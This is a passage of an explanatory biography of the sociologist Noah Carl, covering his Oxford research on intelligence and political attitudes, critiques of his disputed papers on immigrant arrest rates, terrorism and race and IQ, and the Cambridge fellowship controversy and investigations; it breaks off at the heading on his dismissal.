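# Noah Carl: sociology at Oxford, the Cambridge fellowship and independent writing

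## Training and early research at Oxford

Noah Carl is a British sociologist and writer. He completed a doctorate on intelligence and political attitudes at the University of Oxford in 2017 and stayed on at Nuffield College, a graduate college for the social sciences, until the summer of 2018. Later that year, St Edmund's College, Cambridge, appointed him to the Toby Jackman Newton Trust Research Fellowship, a three-year early-career post. Academics objected in an open letter in December 2018, and the college ended the fellowship in April 2019 after complaints about his research. Carl brought a legal claim against the college, which they settled in March 2021. Since leaving Cambridge he has worked outside universities, on his own Substack newsletter and for the Daily Sceptic, a website whose publishing company he joined as a director in October 2021. He has also worked since July 2023 for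 Aporia, an online magazine of which he became an editor.

All three of his degrees are from Oxford: a BA in Human Sciences, which combines biology with the social sciences, then an MSc and a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) in Sociology. When the Adam Smith Institute hosted him for a public lecture in September 2017, its *Noah Carl on left-wing bias in academia* introduced him as a postdoctoral researcher at Nuffield. He left when that contract ended the following summer, according to *Former Nuffield fellow denounced for “racist pseudoscience”* (2018), a report in the student newspaper Cherwell on the protest against his next appointment.

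The Cambridge post was a junior research fellowship. In this kind of fellowship, a college rather than a university department supports a researcher who is finishing a doctorate or has just finished one. The fellow works on their own project, usually for three or four years, with little or no teaching. Competition is stiff and candidates have had short careers, so their early papers matter a great deal. Carl's early papers came mostly from his doctoral work.

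### The thesis

In *Cognitive Ability and Socio-political Beliefs and Attitudes*, Carl (2017) argued that some social facts can be fully understood only by considering stable psychological differences between people, as well as the external causes sociologists tend to look for, such as norms, class position and family upbringing. He asked whether trust in strangers and political opinions vary with cognitive ability, what form the relationship takes, and how much of it remains after controlling for age, gender and social position. He also asked whether psychological differences help to explain why so many academics are on the left.

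The thesis consists of nine papers. Five appeared in the journal *Intelligence*, one in *PLoS One*, one in *Personality and Individual Differences*, and one as a think-tank briefing. The ninth was still under review at *Open Quantitative Sociology & Political Science*, part of OpenPsych, a group of online journals founded outside universities.

Cognitive ability is the thesis's term for intelligence. The concept rests on the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Statisticians can extract the component shared by all the tests in a large battery. Psychologists call this component *g*, and it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. An IQ score is a person's standing on such a battery relative to the rest of the population, with the average set at 100, rather than an absolute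 quantity like height.

A proper IQ test can take an hour or more, which is too long for a household survey. The General Social Survey (GSS), which has questioned representative samples of American adults since 1972 and supplied most of Carl's American data, uses a ten-word vocabulary test instead. For each word, respondents pick the closest in meaning of five alternatives, and their score is the number they get right. Scores correlate at 0.71 with an old US military IQ test, so the two measures share about half their variation. Other factors, including schooling, also affect vocabulary scores. A later analysis of the same survey, *Do Religiosity and Spirituality Differ in Their Relationship with Crystallized Intelligence*, treats the test as a measure of crystallized intelligence (roughly, accumulated knowledge) and describes such tests as dependent on education. Ten words are enough for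 comparing large groups, but they are poor for judging any one person and do not separate ability cleanly from education. The British survey that Carl used, Understanding Society, has a better instrument, with six short tests of memory, arithmetic, number series and verbal fluency.

His main political finding was that Americans with higher scores were more socially liberal, on questions such as abortion, immigration and free speech, and more pro-market, on questions such as nationalisation and trade protection. The social finding held up better than the economic one. In the GSS, after controlling for education, income, race, age and gender, a vocabulary score one standard deviation higher went with 0.28 of a standard deviation more social liberalism, but only 0.09 more support for markets. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) In the 2012 American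 National Election Study, the figure for pro-market views was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Pro-market views also did not always rise steadily with ability, as people in roughly the top tenth were more favourable to welfare and affirmative action than those just below them.

Carl also made a more ambitious claim, that ability accounts for about 40 per cent of the apparent effect of education on political attitudes and that earlier researchers had overestimated what education does. He based this on comparisons such as one in the GSS, where graduates are more socially liberal than people who never finished high school by 1.02 standard deviations, but by only 0.65 once the vocabulary score is added to the model. This reasoning requires ability to come before schooling. Carl anticipated the objection and answered that ability is very stable from late childhood and that IQ at eleven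 strongly predicts later school results. That is a reasonable defence of using an IQ test taken at eleven, but a weaker one for a vocabulary test taken by adults after their schooling, and Carl himself cites evidence that schooling has a lasting effect on cognitive ability. More recently, PsyPost (2026) reported on research led by the psychologist Joshua Isen in which intelligence predicted progressive views, but only after college. If that holds, college may be part of how ability comes to influence political attitudes, which would make it harder to interpret an estimate that separates the two effects.

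Carl acknowledged that researchers cannot assign intelligence at random, and that following the same people over time helps little because their scores barely change. He considered three other ways to identify causes. Head injuries lower ability but also change other things about a person. Changes in the school-leaving age alter schooling, which may shape politics directly. He thought comparing siblings was the most promising approach, but he knew of hardly any survey with matched siblings, a test score and political questions. The thesis therefore establishes associations, some of them robust, but leaves their causes open.

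### Trust, and what adjustment can do

Carl's earliest paper to attract press coverage was *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States* (2014), written with Francesco Billari, who had been one of his supervisors. They used the General Social Survey to test whether more intelligent people are more trusting. Respondents to the survey say whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. Carl and Billari coded "can trust" as one and every other answer as zero, then compared the result with respondents' vocabulary scores.

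Before any adjustment, each extra word a person knew went with an increase of 6.1 percentage points in the chance of trusting others. But people who know more words also tend to have more education and money, either of which might make them more trusting. The researchers therefore used a regression model to compare people alike in education, income, age, gender, race, language, marital status, region and year of interview. With these factors held constant, the increase was 3.6 points per word, about two-fifths smaller. In this sample of 13,568, the remaining gap between people who knew none of the ten words and those who knew all ten was 34 points. Adding parents' education, spouse's education and circumstances at age sixteen hardly changed the estimate.

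This kind of adjustment removes only the influence of things the survey measured, and only as accurately as it measured them. If people in safe neighbourhoods are both better read and more trusting, and the model doesn't include neighbourhood, the vocabulary coefficient will also reflect the effect of neighbourhood. The model also can't show which way causation runs. Adjustment can remove too much as well. Education is partly a result of ability, so holding it constant may remove some of the effect under study, as Carl concedes in the thesis. The raw and adjusted figures are best read together.

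Carl and Billari suggested that intelligent people may be better at judging character or at spotting situations in which others have a reason to cheat. They thought it implausible that such people simply deal with better-off neighbours and colleagues who have less to gain from cheating, since the result held after many controls for social position. But those controls cover respondents and their families and provide little information about the people respondents deal with, so this explanation is more plausible than the paper suggests.

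The second measure was the interviewers' rating of how well each respondent understood the questions. After adjustment, good understanding went with 11 points more trust than poor understanding. Carl and Billari present the associations of both measures with trust as holding among black and white respondents, in every age group and in every decade. The vocabulary association does hold across these groups, although the estimate for black respondents was less than a third of that for white respondents. But the association with interviewers' ratings was not significant among black respondents, among people under 36, in the 1990s or in the 2010s. Carl and Billari attribute this to small samples and a noisy measure. However, they had 11,619 respondents under 36 and only 9,608 aged 36 to 50, where the effect was significant, and the 1990s supplied more interviews than any other decade.

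The paper also tested whether intelligence accounts for the known link between trust and well-being. People who trusted others were about 7 percentage points more likely to report good health and 6 points more likely to call themselves very happy, and these differences changed little when the model included measures of intelligence.

### Paintings, Brexit and the politics of academics

Two later studies had more striking headlines but more limited measurements. *Preference for realistic art predicts support for Brexit*, by Carl, Lindsay Richards and Anthony Heath, came out online in 2018 and in print the next year. It drew on personality research showing that supporters of leaving the European Union score lower on openness to experience, a trait associated with curiosity and a taste for novelty, and higher on conscientiousness. The researchers therefore expected Leave supporters to prefer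 realistic pictures. According to Pacific Standard's *Your Taste in Art Helps Predict Your Support for Brexit*, respondents to a nationally representative survey of 3,600 people in November 2017 each saw four pairs of paintings, with one painting in each pair more realistic and the other more abstract. Leave voters chose the realistic picture more often in all four pairs, by margins of 4 to 10.4 percentage points.

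The more widely repeated figure was larger: people who picked all four realistic paintings were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to support Leave than people who picked one or none, after controls for personal characteristics. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2018) quoted the abstract, which described this difference as about the same as the gap between people with a degree and people with no education. Both gaps compare opposite extremes, which is legitimate but makes the relationship sound stronger than the pair-by-pair margins do. The result also held among people with the same party identity.

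It is less clear what the four pairs of pictures measure. Art History News' *Art and Brexit* (2018) called the choice of works laughable. The "realistic" landscape was an invented, sugary lighthouse scene by Thomas Kinkade, while its "abstract" partner was a fairly literal view of a harbour town. A Francis Bacon portrait represented abstraction against a work by a contemporary realist, and a David Hockney did the same among the still lifes. The mockery is overdone, but the criticism of the design is sound. Bacon and Hockney are famous modern artists, and respondents might choose or avoid their work for reasons unrelated to realism. The study shows that voting Leave is associated with some difference in taste, but it used too few pictures to show that the difference is about realism.

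The thesis's eighth paper began as *Lackademia*, a briefing on politics inside universities that the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, published in March 2017. In it, Carl reported that fewer than 12 per cent of British academics supported right-wing or conservative parties, compared with about half of the public. The figure for academics came from an online poll that *Times Higher Education* had run before the 2015 election. Anyone with a university email address could answer, including administrators. Labour had 46 per cent, the Greens 22 and the Conservatives 11.

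Carl then found that intelligence could not explain the gap. In Understanding Society, 36 per cent of people with the top 5 per cent of test scores supported the Conservatives, almost exactly the share in the general population. Openness explained more. Among those high scorers, each standard deviation increase in openness was associated with a drop of 8 to 9 percentage points in support for the Conservatives or UKIP. But 27 per cent of the high scorers who were also in the top fifth for openness still supported the Conservatives, so most of the gap between the general population and the 11 per cent figure remained unexplained. For the rest, Carl pointed to self-selection, conformity and discrimination, relying on other people's research.

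The sharpest criticism came from the journalist who had written up the poll. In *Adam Smith Institute ‘lurch to the left’ report*, Morgan (2017) objected that 1,019 self-selected replies could not support the argument, least of all the claim that academics had moved left since the 1960s. Carl had based that claim on a comparison between the poll and surveys by the sociologist A. H. Halsey, in which Conservative support fell from 35 per cent in 1964 to 18 per cent in 1989. Halsey had drawn his names systematically from a yearbook and asked which party people felt closest to, whereas the poll's respondents chose to take part and were asked how they would vote. Carl stated both caveats himself. He also printed Halsey's other series, in which academics placed themselves on a left-right scale and barely moved in twenty-five years, but set it aside as a poor measure because it mixes economic and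 social views. The newspapers reported fewer of these details. The Adam Smith Institute's *Lackademia paper stirs up interest across major national papers* reproduces a *Daily Telegraph* report which says "a survey has found" that eight in ten lecturers were left-wing.

Carl turned out to be right that academics lean left. The political scientist Chris Hanretty looked at academics in Understanding Society, a survey whose respondents do not select themselves, and found a similar spread of party support. Carl's reply to his critics, the last paper in the thesis, used data on 107 academics from the 2015 British Election Study. They were 0.84 of a standard deviation more socially liberal than the public and 0.38 further left on economics, though the economic gap was no longer statistically significant when he applied the survey's weights. The long-term trend remains much less certain.

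Morgan also complained that the report offered no evidence for its claim that like-minded universities lead to biased scholarship and curbs on free speech. Carl cited examples of these harms but had not measured them. One example, in the thesis version, concerns theories about group differences in intelligence, which he says academics often reject on moral grounds. During his Nuffield years he also published in the OpenPsych journals, on immigrants and on terrorism.

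## The disputed papers on immigration, race and intelligence

Carl's critics focused on a few papers. Ben van der Merwe (2018), in *It might be a pseudo science*, named three from OpenPsych. One compared British attitudes to immigrants with immigrants' arrest rates, and two were about whether larger Muslim populations make Islamist terrorism more likely. The World Socialist Web Site (2019), a Trotskyist publication, added a paper relating average IQ to prosperity across British local authorities, objecting that the paper heavily implied IQ causes prosperity. Carl's defenders thought his real offence was writing an article on whether scholars should debate race, genes and IQ at all.

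### Attitudes to immigrants and arrest rates

Carl began his 2016 paper on immigration with two findings that seem to conflict. Members of the public typically overestimate the immigrant share of the population by 10 to 15 percentage points. But psychologists who study stereotype accuracy have often found that people's beliefs about groups closely match measured group averages. Jussim et al. (2018), who work in this field, argue in *Unasked Questions* that social scientists went about 70 years without testing whether stereotypes are inaccurate, partly because of norms about which findings are acceptable. Carl wanted to know whether British people's views of particular nationalities were as wrong as their guesses about the total number of immigrants.

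Carl used a YouGov poll to measure public opinion. Respondents said whether there should be more, the same number of, fewer or no immigrants from each country, according to *Are Danes’ Immigration Policy Preferences Based on Accurate Stereotypes?* (Kirkegaard, Carl and Bjerrekær, 2020). Carl turned the answers into a net opposition score for each of 23 nationalities.

Carl measured crime using arrests by London's Metropolitan Police from 2008 to 2012, according to *Stereotypes about immigrant criminality*, a 2016 blog post by the psychologist James Thompson that reproduces the abstract. Carl took the logarithm of each nationality's arrest rate. On a log scale, an increase from 10 to 20 arrests per thousand people is the same size as an increase from 20 to 40, so a few nationalities with very high rates don't dominate the result.

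The correlation between opposition and logged arrest rates was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.59, so about 59 per cent of the variation in opposition is associated with arrest rates. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 23 data points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.90, which corresponds to between 27 and 81 per cent of the variation. The correlation with arrests for violent crime was also 0.77. In their 2020 paper, Kirkegaard and colleagues put the British correlation at 0.69 and did not mention logs, which may explain the difference.

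Carl then checked whether the pattern could come from general opposition to non-white people, non-Westerners, Muslims, foreigners who don't speak English, or people from countries with low average IQ. He reported that none of these accounted for it. He concluded that the results were consistent with a model in which rational beliefs about each group inform people's preferences. He called the evidence circumstantial and named the lack of data on immigrants' education, income and welfare use as the main limitation. In the abstract, he claimed that public beliefs are "more accurate than is often assumed", which is weaker than the "largely accurate" quoted in press reports.

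Nobody asked the respondents what they believed about crime, and Kirkegaard and colleagues themselves describe the stereotypes in the British study as "unmeasured". A person may want fewer immigrants from a country because of wages, religion or newspaper headlines, and that country's emigrants may also have a high arrest rate for reasons the person has never thought about.

### What a correlation across nationalities leaves out

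An invented example shows how little we can learn about individuals from such a correlation. Suppose police arrest 5 in every 100 young men and 1 in every 100 other people in one year, whatever their nationality, and arrest nobody twice. Three imaginary nationalities differ only in how many young men they include.

| Invented nationality | Young men per 1,000 people | Arrests of young men | Arrests of everyone else | Total arrests per 1,000 | Net opposition |
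|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 300 | 15 | 7 | 22 | 20 |
| C | 500 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 30 |

The correlation between arrests and opposition is exactly 1. Yet a young man from C is no more likely to be arrested than a young man from A, and 970 of every 1,000 people from C are not arrested during the year.

Policing can produce the same pattern. Suppose instead that the three nationalities have the same mix of ages and sexes, and that 40 in every 1,000 people from each commit an offence. If police stop people from C more often, they might catch 10 offenders from A, 20 from B and 30 from C. The correlation is again 1, although the groups offend at the same rate.

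Differences in age and sex weaken Carl's claim less than unequal policing would. Stereotype accuracy concerns group averages, whatever their cause, so someone who thinks one group has more arrests per head can be right even if that group's youth fully explains the difference. Carl also attributed differences between immigrant groups to several causes, including who chooses to emigrate and perhaps how the host country treats them. Age differences do undermine any inference from the averages to the character of a nationality or the risk that a particular applicant poses. Unequal policing would make arrests a poor measure of offending, so a belief that matches arrest rates may still be false.

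Both problems occur in real data. A New Statesman (2026) analysis of offending by nationality tried to adjust for age and sex and found little difference between Afghan men (five per 10,000) and men with British nationalities (seven per 10,000). That calculation is also rough because it used population figures by ethnicity, and Ministry of Justice officials consider the police records "not reliable for nationality". Queen Mary University of London's *Arabic people nearly 50 times more likely to be stopped and scanned* describes large ethnic disparities in police use of mobile fingerprint scanners in 2019 and 2020. The Metropolitan Police was among the heaviest users, with 34 scans per 10,000 people.

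Even the size of each group is uncertain. Full Fact's *Has Britain been hit by a Romanian crimewave?* examined newspaper stories about the Metropolitan Police's arrests of foreign nationals. It found two figures for the number of Romanians in Britain. One, 68,000, counted people whose first language was Romanian, and the other, 94,000, came from the European Union's statistical office. For the same number of arrests, the smaller figure gives an arrest rate 38 per cent higher. Errors of this size wouldn't necessarily eliminate a correlation of 0.77, but they matter when there are only 23 data points.

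The correlation did not weaken for violent crime, where police have less discretion about whom to pursue. This counts in Carl's favour, because the correlation should have weakened if heavier policing of minor or immigration offences drove the result.

### The critics and the replies

Niko Yiannakoulias, a geographer at McMaster University in Canada, thought the immigration paper worthless. *Who is Noah Carl* (2018), a profile on a personal blog, quotes him as saying it "offers no insight on the matter" either way and that nobody should publish research this bad in any form. Newspapers called him an external reviewer, but he made the criticism in a blog post, not a journal review. His verdict is too harsh, because it is useful to know that the nationalities with higher arrest rates are also less welcome. His criticism is stronger if the question is whether crime explains the opposition. Carl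 answered him on the OpenPsych forum. Toby Young, a journalist who defended Carl in the Spectator, called Carl's responses to challenges to the paper robust.

The Danish study was a more substantial answer because Carl and his co-authors measured beliefs directly. They collected 850 online responses in 2017 and kept the 476 that passed their quality checks. Respondents estimated whether immigrants from each of 32 countries paid more to the state than they received from it, and the researchers compared these estimates with figures from the Danish finance ministry. Average estimates correlated with the official figures at 0.81. The correlation for the typical individual was lower, at 0.62, because averaging cancels out personal errors. Respondents also rated immigrants from countries with larger Muslim populations more favourably than the official figures warranted.

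This supplies the step missing from the British paper, but for public finances in Denmark rather than crime in Britain. Respondents' average estimates also correlated at 0.98 with how many immigrants they wanted from each country. Kirkegaard and colleagues took this as evidence that accurate stereotypes partly shape preferences. A correlation this high could equally mean that people have one general opinion of each country and express it in both answers.

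Kirkegaard and colleagues also considered whether stereotypes might create the differences they describe, for instance by leading employers to turn people away. They replied that Japanese immigrants had the lowest arrest rate in the British study, which simple prejudice against non-white or non-Christian groups would not predict. They added that immigrants' education, usually complete before they arrive, helps to explain how they fare. These are reasonable points about jobs and income, but they don't settle whether police treat nationalities alike.

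Clément Mouhot, a Cambridge mathematician who helped to organise the open letter against Carl's appointment, told the Guardian in December 2018 that Carl's work relied on "selective use of data and unsound statistical methods". The letter referred to "vital errors in data analysis and interpretation", as quoted in Mangal Media's *Solidarity with Cambridge University Students in their Struggle Against Scientific Racism*. In Carl's defence, Quillette's *Academics’ Mobbing of a Young Scholar Must Be Denounced* (2018) complained that the signatories did not name the papers that contained the alleged errors. Heterodox Academy, an association that campaigns for a wider range of opinion in universities, said the letter gave virtually no evidence for very damaging claims.

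That complaint about the letter is fair, but it does not show that the papers were sound. Young added that no journal had retracted Carl's work or asked him for a correction in response to a complaint, and that distinguished journals were unlikely to have published a pseudoscientist. However, the journals he had in mind published Carl's work on trust and political attitudes, while the disputed papers appeared mostly in OpenPsych.

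Critics objected on ethical grounds to how the work might be used, as well as to its quality. Barnes (2018), in *Hundreds of academics demand Cambridge investigate researcher accused of publishing ‘racist pseudoscience’*, quotes the signatories' warning that such work could help to justify policies that harm vulnerable people. Far-right sites had taken up the immigration paper, often mentioning Carl's Oxford post. InfoWars, an American conspiracy site, wrote that "these immigrants commit more crime", which treats arrests as crimes but otherwise stays close to the correlation. A far-right French politician's headline, "Study Validates Prejudices", went well beyond it. Carl said that others had widely mischaracterised the paper. An author can't control headlines but can expect them on a subject this inflammatory, and Carl could have included a plain warning about individuals and policing in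 a single paragraph.

### Muslim population share and terrorism

In *A global analysis of Islamist violence*, Carl related the percentage of Muslims in a country's population to Islamist violence there. He did the same for Western countries alone in *An analysis of Islamist terrorism across Western countries*. The World Socialist Web Site presents the two papers as asserting that a large Muslim share causes a greater threat, whereas van der Merwe's first article describes them as examining whether it does.

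Some relationship is almost inevitable, since a country with hardly any Muslims has hardly anyone who could carry out an Islamist attack. It is more informative to ask how steep the relationship is and what else differs between the countries, such as civil wars or military action abroad. A comparison of whole countries cannot show the risk that any individual Muslim poses, for the same reason as in the invented example above.

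Critics objected more to the data than to the statistics. As van der Merwe wrote in the opinion piece *No, objecting to Cambridge’s appointment of a eugenicist* (2018), one of Carl's sources was TheReligionOfPeace.com, an anti-Muslim website that the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik cited four times in his manifesto. Van der Merwe reported that the site's criteria were broad enough to include domestic violence and robbery. If so, its data did not measure terrorism alone, which is a substantive fault whatever one thinks of the site's politics.

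### Race, genes and IQ

Young insisted that Carl had never published research linking race, genes and IQ, and that his actual crime was a 2018 article in the journal *Evolutionary Psychological Science*. In it, Carl disputes the view that discussing the subject always does society more harm than good. He argues that nobody has demonstrated this and that restricting debate is also harmful.

His best argument is that moral equality should not depend on a scientific result. People who insist that a genetic difference between groups would justify racism will have conceded the argument to racists if anyone ever finds one. He also argues that the opposite belief, that people are born as blank slates, has served tyrants too, and he lists cases where silence did harm. In one, officials in English towns were slow to act against gangs who sexually abused girls, partly for fear of being called racist.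 Carl acknowledges that this case does not directly concern race, genes and IQ. *The Fallacy of Equating the Hereditarian Hypothesis with Racism* makes much the same argument and adds that suppressing such research could erode public trust in other areas of science.

Carl concludes only that one can't take for granted that stifling debate is ethical. But some of the scholars he answers were not calling for debate to be stifled. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom he quotes, argued that people should demand more evidence for a claim when the consequences of being wrong are serious. A scholar can follow that rule while debating freely, so Carl's examples of censorship and harassment don't count against it.

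The argument centres on the hereditarian hypothesis, which holds that genes explain part of the average differences in IQ scores between racial groups. This is separate from the well-supported finding that genes explain part of the differences between individuals. In the standard illustration, a gardener sows handfuls of seed from one mixed bag in good soil and in poor soil. Differences in height within each plot may be entirely genetic because the soil is uniform, while the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil. Evidence that genes matter within groups therefore cannot settle why groups differ. Carl said that the hypothesis might be true and that scholars should be free to discuss it, but he did not say that anyone had proved it.

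Most geneticists and psychologists regard a genetic explanation of racial gaps in IQ as unsupported, and many call research defending it pseudoscience. Turkheimer et al. (2017) make the psychologists' case against treating it as part of the scientific consensus in *Charles Murray is once again peddling junk science about race and IQ*. Geneticists add that racial categories are a poor guide to ancestry. *Race, genetics and pseudoscience* (2019), an explainer on the geneticist Ewan Birney's website, notes that most Europeans descend from at least three populations that mixed within the last 10,000 years, and that the neat coloured clusters in genetic plots have misled many readers.

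Recent writing has not softened this judgement, as the title of Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* shows. A small group of researchers still defends the hypothesis, and much of the current dispute is about responsibility and motive. *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (Hicks, 2024) criticises a defence by the psychologist Michael Woodley of Menie and others, who attributed their opponents' position to political ideology. Hicks objects that they accept responsibility for keeping values out of their research but not for how others use it.

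Academic freedom is a separate question. In March 2026, the blog Why Evolution Is True published a letter in its post *The taboo idea you can’t discuss in academia*. In the letter, academics defended the right of Nathan Cofnas, a philosopher who supports the hypothesis, to argue for it at Ghent University. According to the post, the letter took no position on the data.

### The journals and the London conference

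Most journals would have questioned the immigration and terrorism papers more closely than the OpenPsych journals did. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on OpenPsych, Emil Kirkegaard and Davide Piffer founded the journals in 2014 after struggling to publish in mainstream outlets. Reviewers needed neither an advanced degree nor expertise in the subject. Of thirteen known reviewers in 2020, eight appeared to have doctorates and two were anonymous.

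Van der Merwe, who called OpenPsych a "pseudoscience factory-farm", reported that Carl was its second most prolific author and one of its reviewers. Two people wrote half the reviews of Carl's papers there. One was Kirkegaard, whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree in linguistics. Cherwell names Kirkegaard and John Fuerst, a self-described "race realist", as reviewers of one of the terrorism papers. A reviewer without credentials can still be right, but peer review depends on independence, and here a few people regularly assessed one another's work.

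Carl and others in the same circle also wrote for the journal *Mankind Quarterly*. In Retraction Watch's *Prof who lost emeritus status for views on race and intelligence* (2019), the science writer Angela Saini called it "notoriously pseudoscientific" and said that Nazi race scientists had helped to found it after the war. Prospect calls it dubious. The Pioneer Fund, an American foundation whose original purpose was "race betterment", backed the journal. By van der Merwe's count, 11 of the 15 most frequent OpenPsych authors had written for *Mankind Quarterly* in the previous three years, and nine of those 11 had spoken at the London Conference on Intelligence.

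This was an invitation-only meeting on intelligence, race and eugenics (the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children). Thompson organised it, and it took place at University College London at least three times between 2014 and 2017. The student newspaper London Student revealed the meetings on 10 January 2018 in *Exposed* (Van Der Merwe, 2018). The university said it had neither approved nor known about them. According to Cherwell, speakers argued that racial mixing lowers the quality of a population and that male hormone levels explain why some countries win more Nobel Prizes.

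Van der Merwe's New Statesman article that February said Carl had spoken at the conference twice. Barnes reported in December that the exact content of his presentation was unknown, so the other speakers' claims are no guide to his own. Carl said that others had mischaracterised the conference, and he and fourteen other attendees published a defence. *Communicating intelligence research* (Woodley of Menie, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) complained of "media misrepresentation". It was a four-page letter to *Intelligence*, the journal that had published much of Carl's doctoral work. Four of the fifteen signatories, Richard Lynn, Gerhard Meisenberg, Heiner Rindermann and Jan te Nijenhuis, sat on the journal's editorial board, according to van der Merwe's article. The letter's publication there is therefore weak evidence that the wider field agreed.

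Nuffield College kept Carl on until his contract ended that summer. When the blogger behind *Who is Noah Carl* later asked why his profile had vanished from the college website, Nuffield replied that it routinely removes the profiles of people who leave. After the Cambridge dispute began, three Nuffield postgraduates defended him in a letter to the Times, arguing that popularity should not replace intellectual debate. Young welcomed their letter in *Will Noah Carl get a fair hearing?* Another Nuffield student told Cherwell that Carl "absolutely is not uncovering uncomfortable truths". One of his defenders there said that the signatories of the open letter against him lacked the expertise to judge his research, and that this was a job for peer reviewers. Kirkegaard and his colleagues had peer-reviewed the OpenPsych papers.

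## The Cambridge fellowship, the investigations and the settlement

When St Edmund's College chose Carl, it considered the work he submitted, his Oxford doctorate and his references, but not his OpenPsych papers or the London Conference on Intelligence. Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, published details of the process after the college answered Freedom of Information requests. One panel drew up the shortlist, a second panel of seven interviewed the candidates, and a Nomination Committee met on 26 April 2018 and recommended Carl for a fellowship. Matthew Bullock, the Master (head) of the college, chaired all three. The award became national news in December 2018, which some accounts mistakenly give as the date it was made.

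### The students' complaint

Students at St Edmund's learned about Carl's research in late November 2018. According to Varsity, someone at an academic conference asked one of them whether St Edmund's was "the college with the eugenics researcher". The combination room, the college's student union, held a packed emergency meeting on 25 November and wrote a letter to the fellows, which more than 200 people signed.

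The students asked whether the people who appointed Carl had known about the London conference, and worried that he had not disclosed it. They also feared that he might teach minority students whom he believed to be less intelligent, and reported that some students already found his presence in shared spaces distressing. A college should take such distress seriously. But in their letter they attributed to Carl a belief that minority students are less intelligent, and his article on race, genes and IQ does not go that far.

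Student representatives read the letter to the college council the next evening. On 5 December Bullock emailed students to say that the college would run two procedures. Three senior fellows with no prior direct involvement would investigate the complaints about Carl under the college's human resources rules. A committee from other colleges, chaired by a lawyer, would investigate the complaints about his appointment. The complaints about the appointment also concerned Bullock, so he withdrew from both procedures and asked the Bursar, who manages the college's finances, to oversee them. A week later Bullock (2018) published the same plan in *Statement from the Master regarding complaints and recent media coverage* and promised an investigation that would be "independent, objective, fair and transparent".

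### The open letter and the counter-petition

Some students thought the college was moving too slowly and had approached academics elsewhere in the university, which led to the open letter. National newspapers were reporting on it by 7 December. The letter called Carl's work "ethically suspect and methodologically flawed" and accused Cambridge of lending its name to "racist pseudoscience". The full text, which Mangal Media reposted, demands that the college, the university and the Newton Trust publicly dissociate themselves from research that correlates race, genes, intelligence and criminality "in order to explain one by the other". It also demands that the university investigate the appointment independently of the college, with experts from the relevant disciplines reviewing all of Carl's academic work. Varsity later described the letter as calling for the termination of the fellowship,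 but the letter did not explicitly ask for that.

Reports of the number of signatures vary about sevenfold because they count different people on different dates. On 7 December, Cherwell reported over 200 academics and Barnes more than 300. By the following July, when Varsity reported on Carl's legal fund, the total was 586 academics and 874 students, or 1,460 people. *Cambridge university college sacks academic over links to far-right extremists* (Busby, 2019) gives a figure of more than 1,000, which must include students. *Noah Carl’s only crime is being a conservative* (Young), written just after the dismissal, still gives the early figure of over 200 academics. The students' own letter to the fellows adds to the confusion because it also had just over 200 signatures.

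Quillette, an online magazine, launched a counter-petition on 7 December and published comments from six prominent academics. The philosopher Peter Singer agreed with the magazine that the letter gave no specifics. He argued that a university acting on such a letter would violate academic freedom and the principle that people should give evidence for their claims. Another philosopher, Jeff McMahan, pointed out that the first demand seemed to rule out explaining any aspect of intelligence by an individual's genes, which is well-established science. The signatories probably meant explanations of racial differences, since race comes first in their list, but McMahan was right about the wording. The economist Tyler Cowen called the affair a witch hunt but admitted that he did not know the full case.

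The counter-petition had over 1,400 signatures by late May 2019, according to Quillette's *Noah Carl* (2019). After the dismissal, the magazine collected more than 600 signatures from professors and lecturers, slightly more than the number of academics who had signed the open letter. These signature counts are not evidence about the quality of the papers.

Campbell, an undergraduate and friend of Carl's, wrote to every Oxford academic who had signed the open letter to ask for their reasons, but *The truth about Noah Carl* quotes only two replies. John Parrington, a pharmacologist, said that he had looked closely at the published work and considered it "racism masquerading as scholarly enquiry". A classicist said that she had googled Carl and been convinced by what she found. Two replies are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that signatories differed in how carefully they read Carl's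 work before signing.

Carl has since compiled a database of 81 letters in which academics condemned a particular scholar or called for sanctions. *Academic petitions and open letters* reports a median of 300 signatories, so the letter against him was large. He argues that such letters break the scholarly rule of addressing the argument rather than the person. This is a fair objection to the open letter's accusations, but less so to its second demand, that experts examine the work.

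### The two investigations

No such expert review took place. An outsider examined how the college had appointed Carl, but the complaint about his research, which most needed independent specialists, went to a panel of the college's own fellows.

The outsider was Sir Patrick Elias, a retired judge who had once taught law at Cambridge. He rejected the complaints about the recruitment procedure. According to Tettenborn's *The lynch mobbing of Noah Carl* (2019), Elias concluded that the college had "fairly selected the best candidate" and that Carl had no duty to mention his other activities unless asked. Cherwell reports that the recruitment process prevented the college from considering anything outside the application, and that the review recommended changes to the procedure. One student told the newspaper that the result defied belief.

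Varsity later reported "potential failures of disclosure" by Carl about the conference and some of his papers, and a suggestion that he had tried to "downplay their existence". It attributed the finding to the first investigation in one place and to a senior fellow of the college in another. This remains an allegation, and it is hard to reconcile with Elias's view that Carl had no duty to volunteer the information.

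The special investigation panel, which examined Carl's research and associations, found that a body of his published work "did not comply with established criteria for research ethics and integrity" and was poor scholarship. It also found that he had collaborated with several people "known to hold extremist views" while producing that work. The panel saw a serious risk that his appointment could make the college a platform for views that might incite racial or religious hatred, and found that his conduct over his publications had harmed the atmosphere in the college. Members of the college complained that the investigation lacked independence and representation.

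Students kept protesting while the investigations ran. About 45 demonstrated in late January 2019, and on 1 February the college emailed three students, all from ethnic minorities, about breaches of discipline. The college said demonstrators had entered a closed corridor, trapped mostly female staff in their offices, and banged and kicked on the doors. Varsity described the protest as peaceful and disputed the college's description of "grown men" trapping women, because photographs showed roughly equal numbers of men and women. Those numbers do not establish what happened at the doors. The college asked for written apologies. One student apologised for any distress, two refused, and the college took no further action.

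### The dismissal

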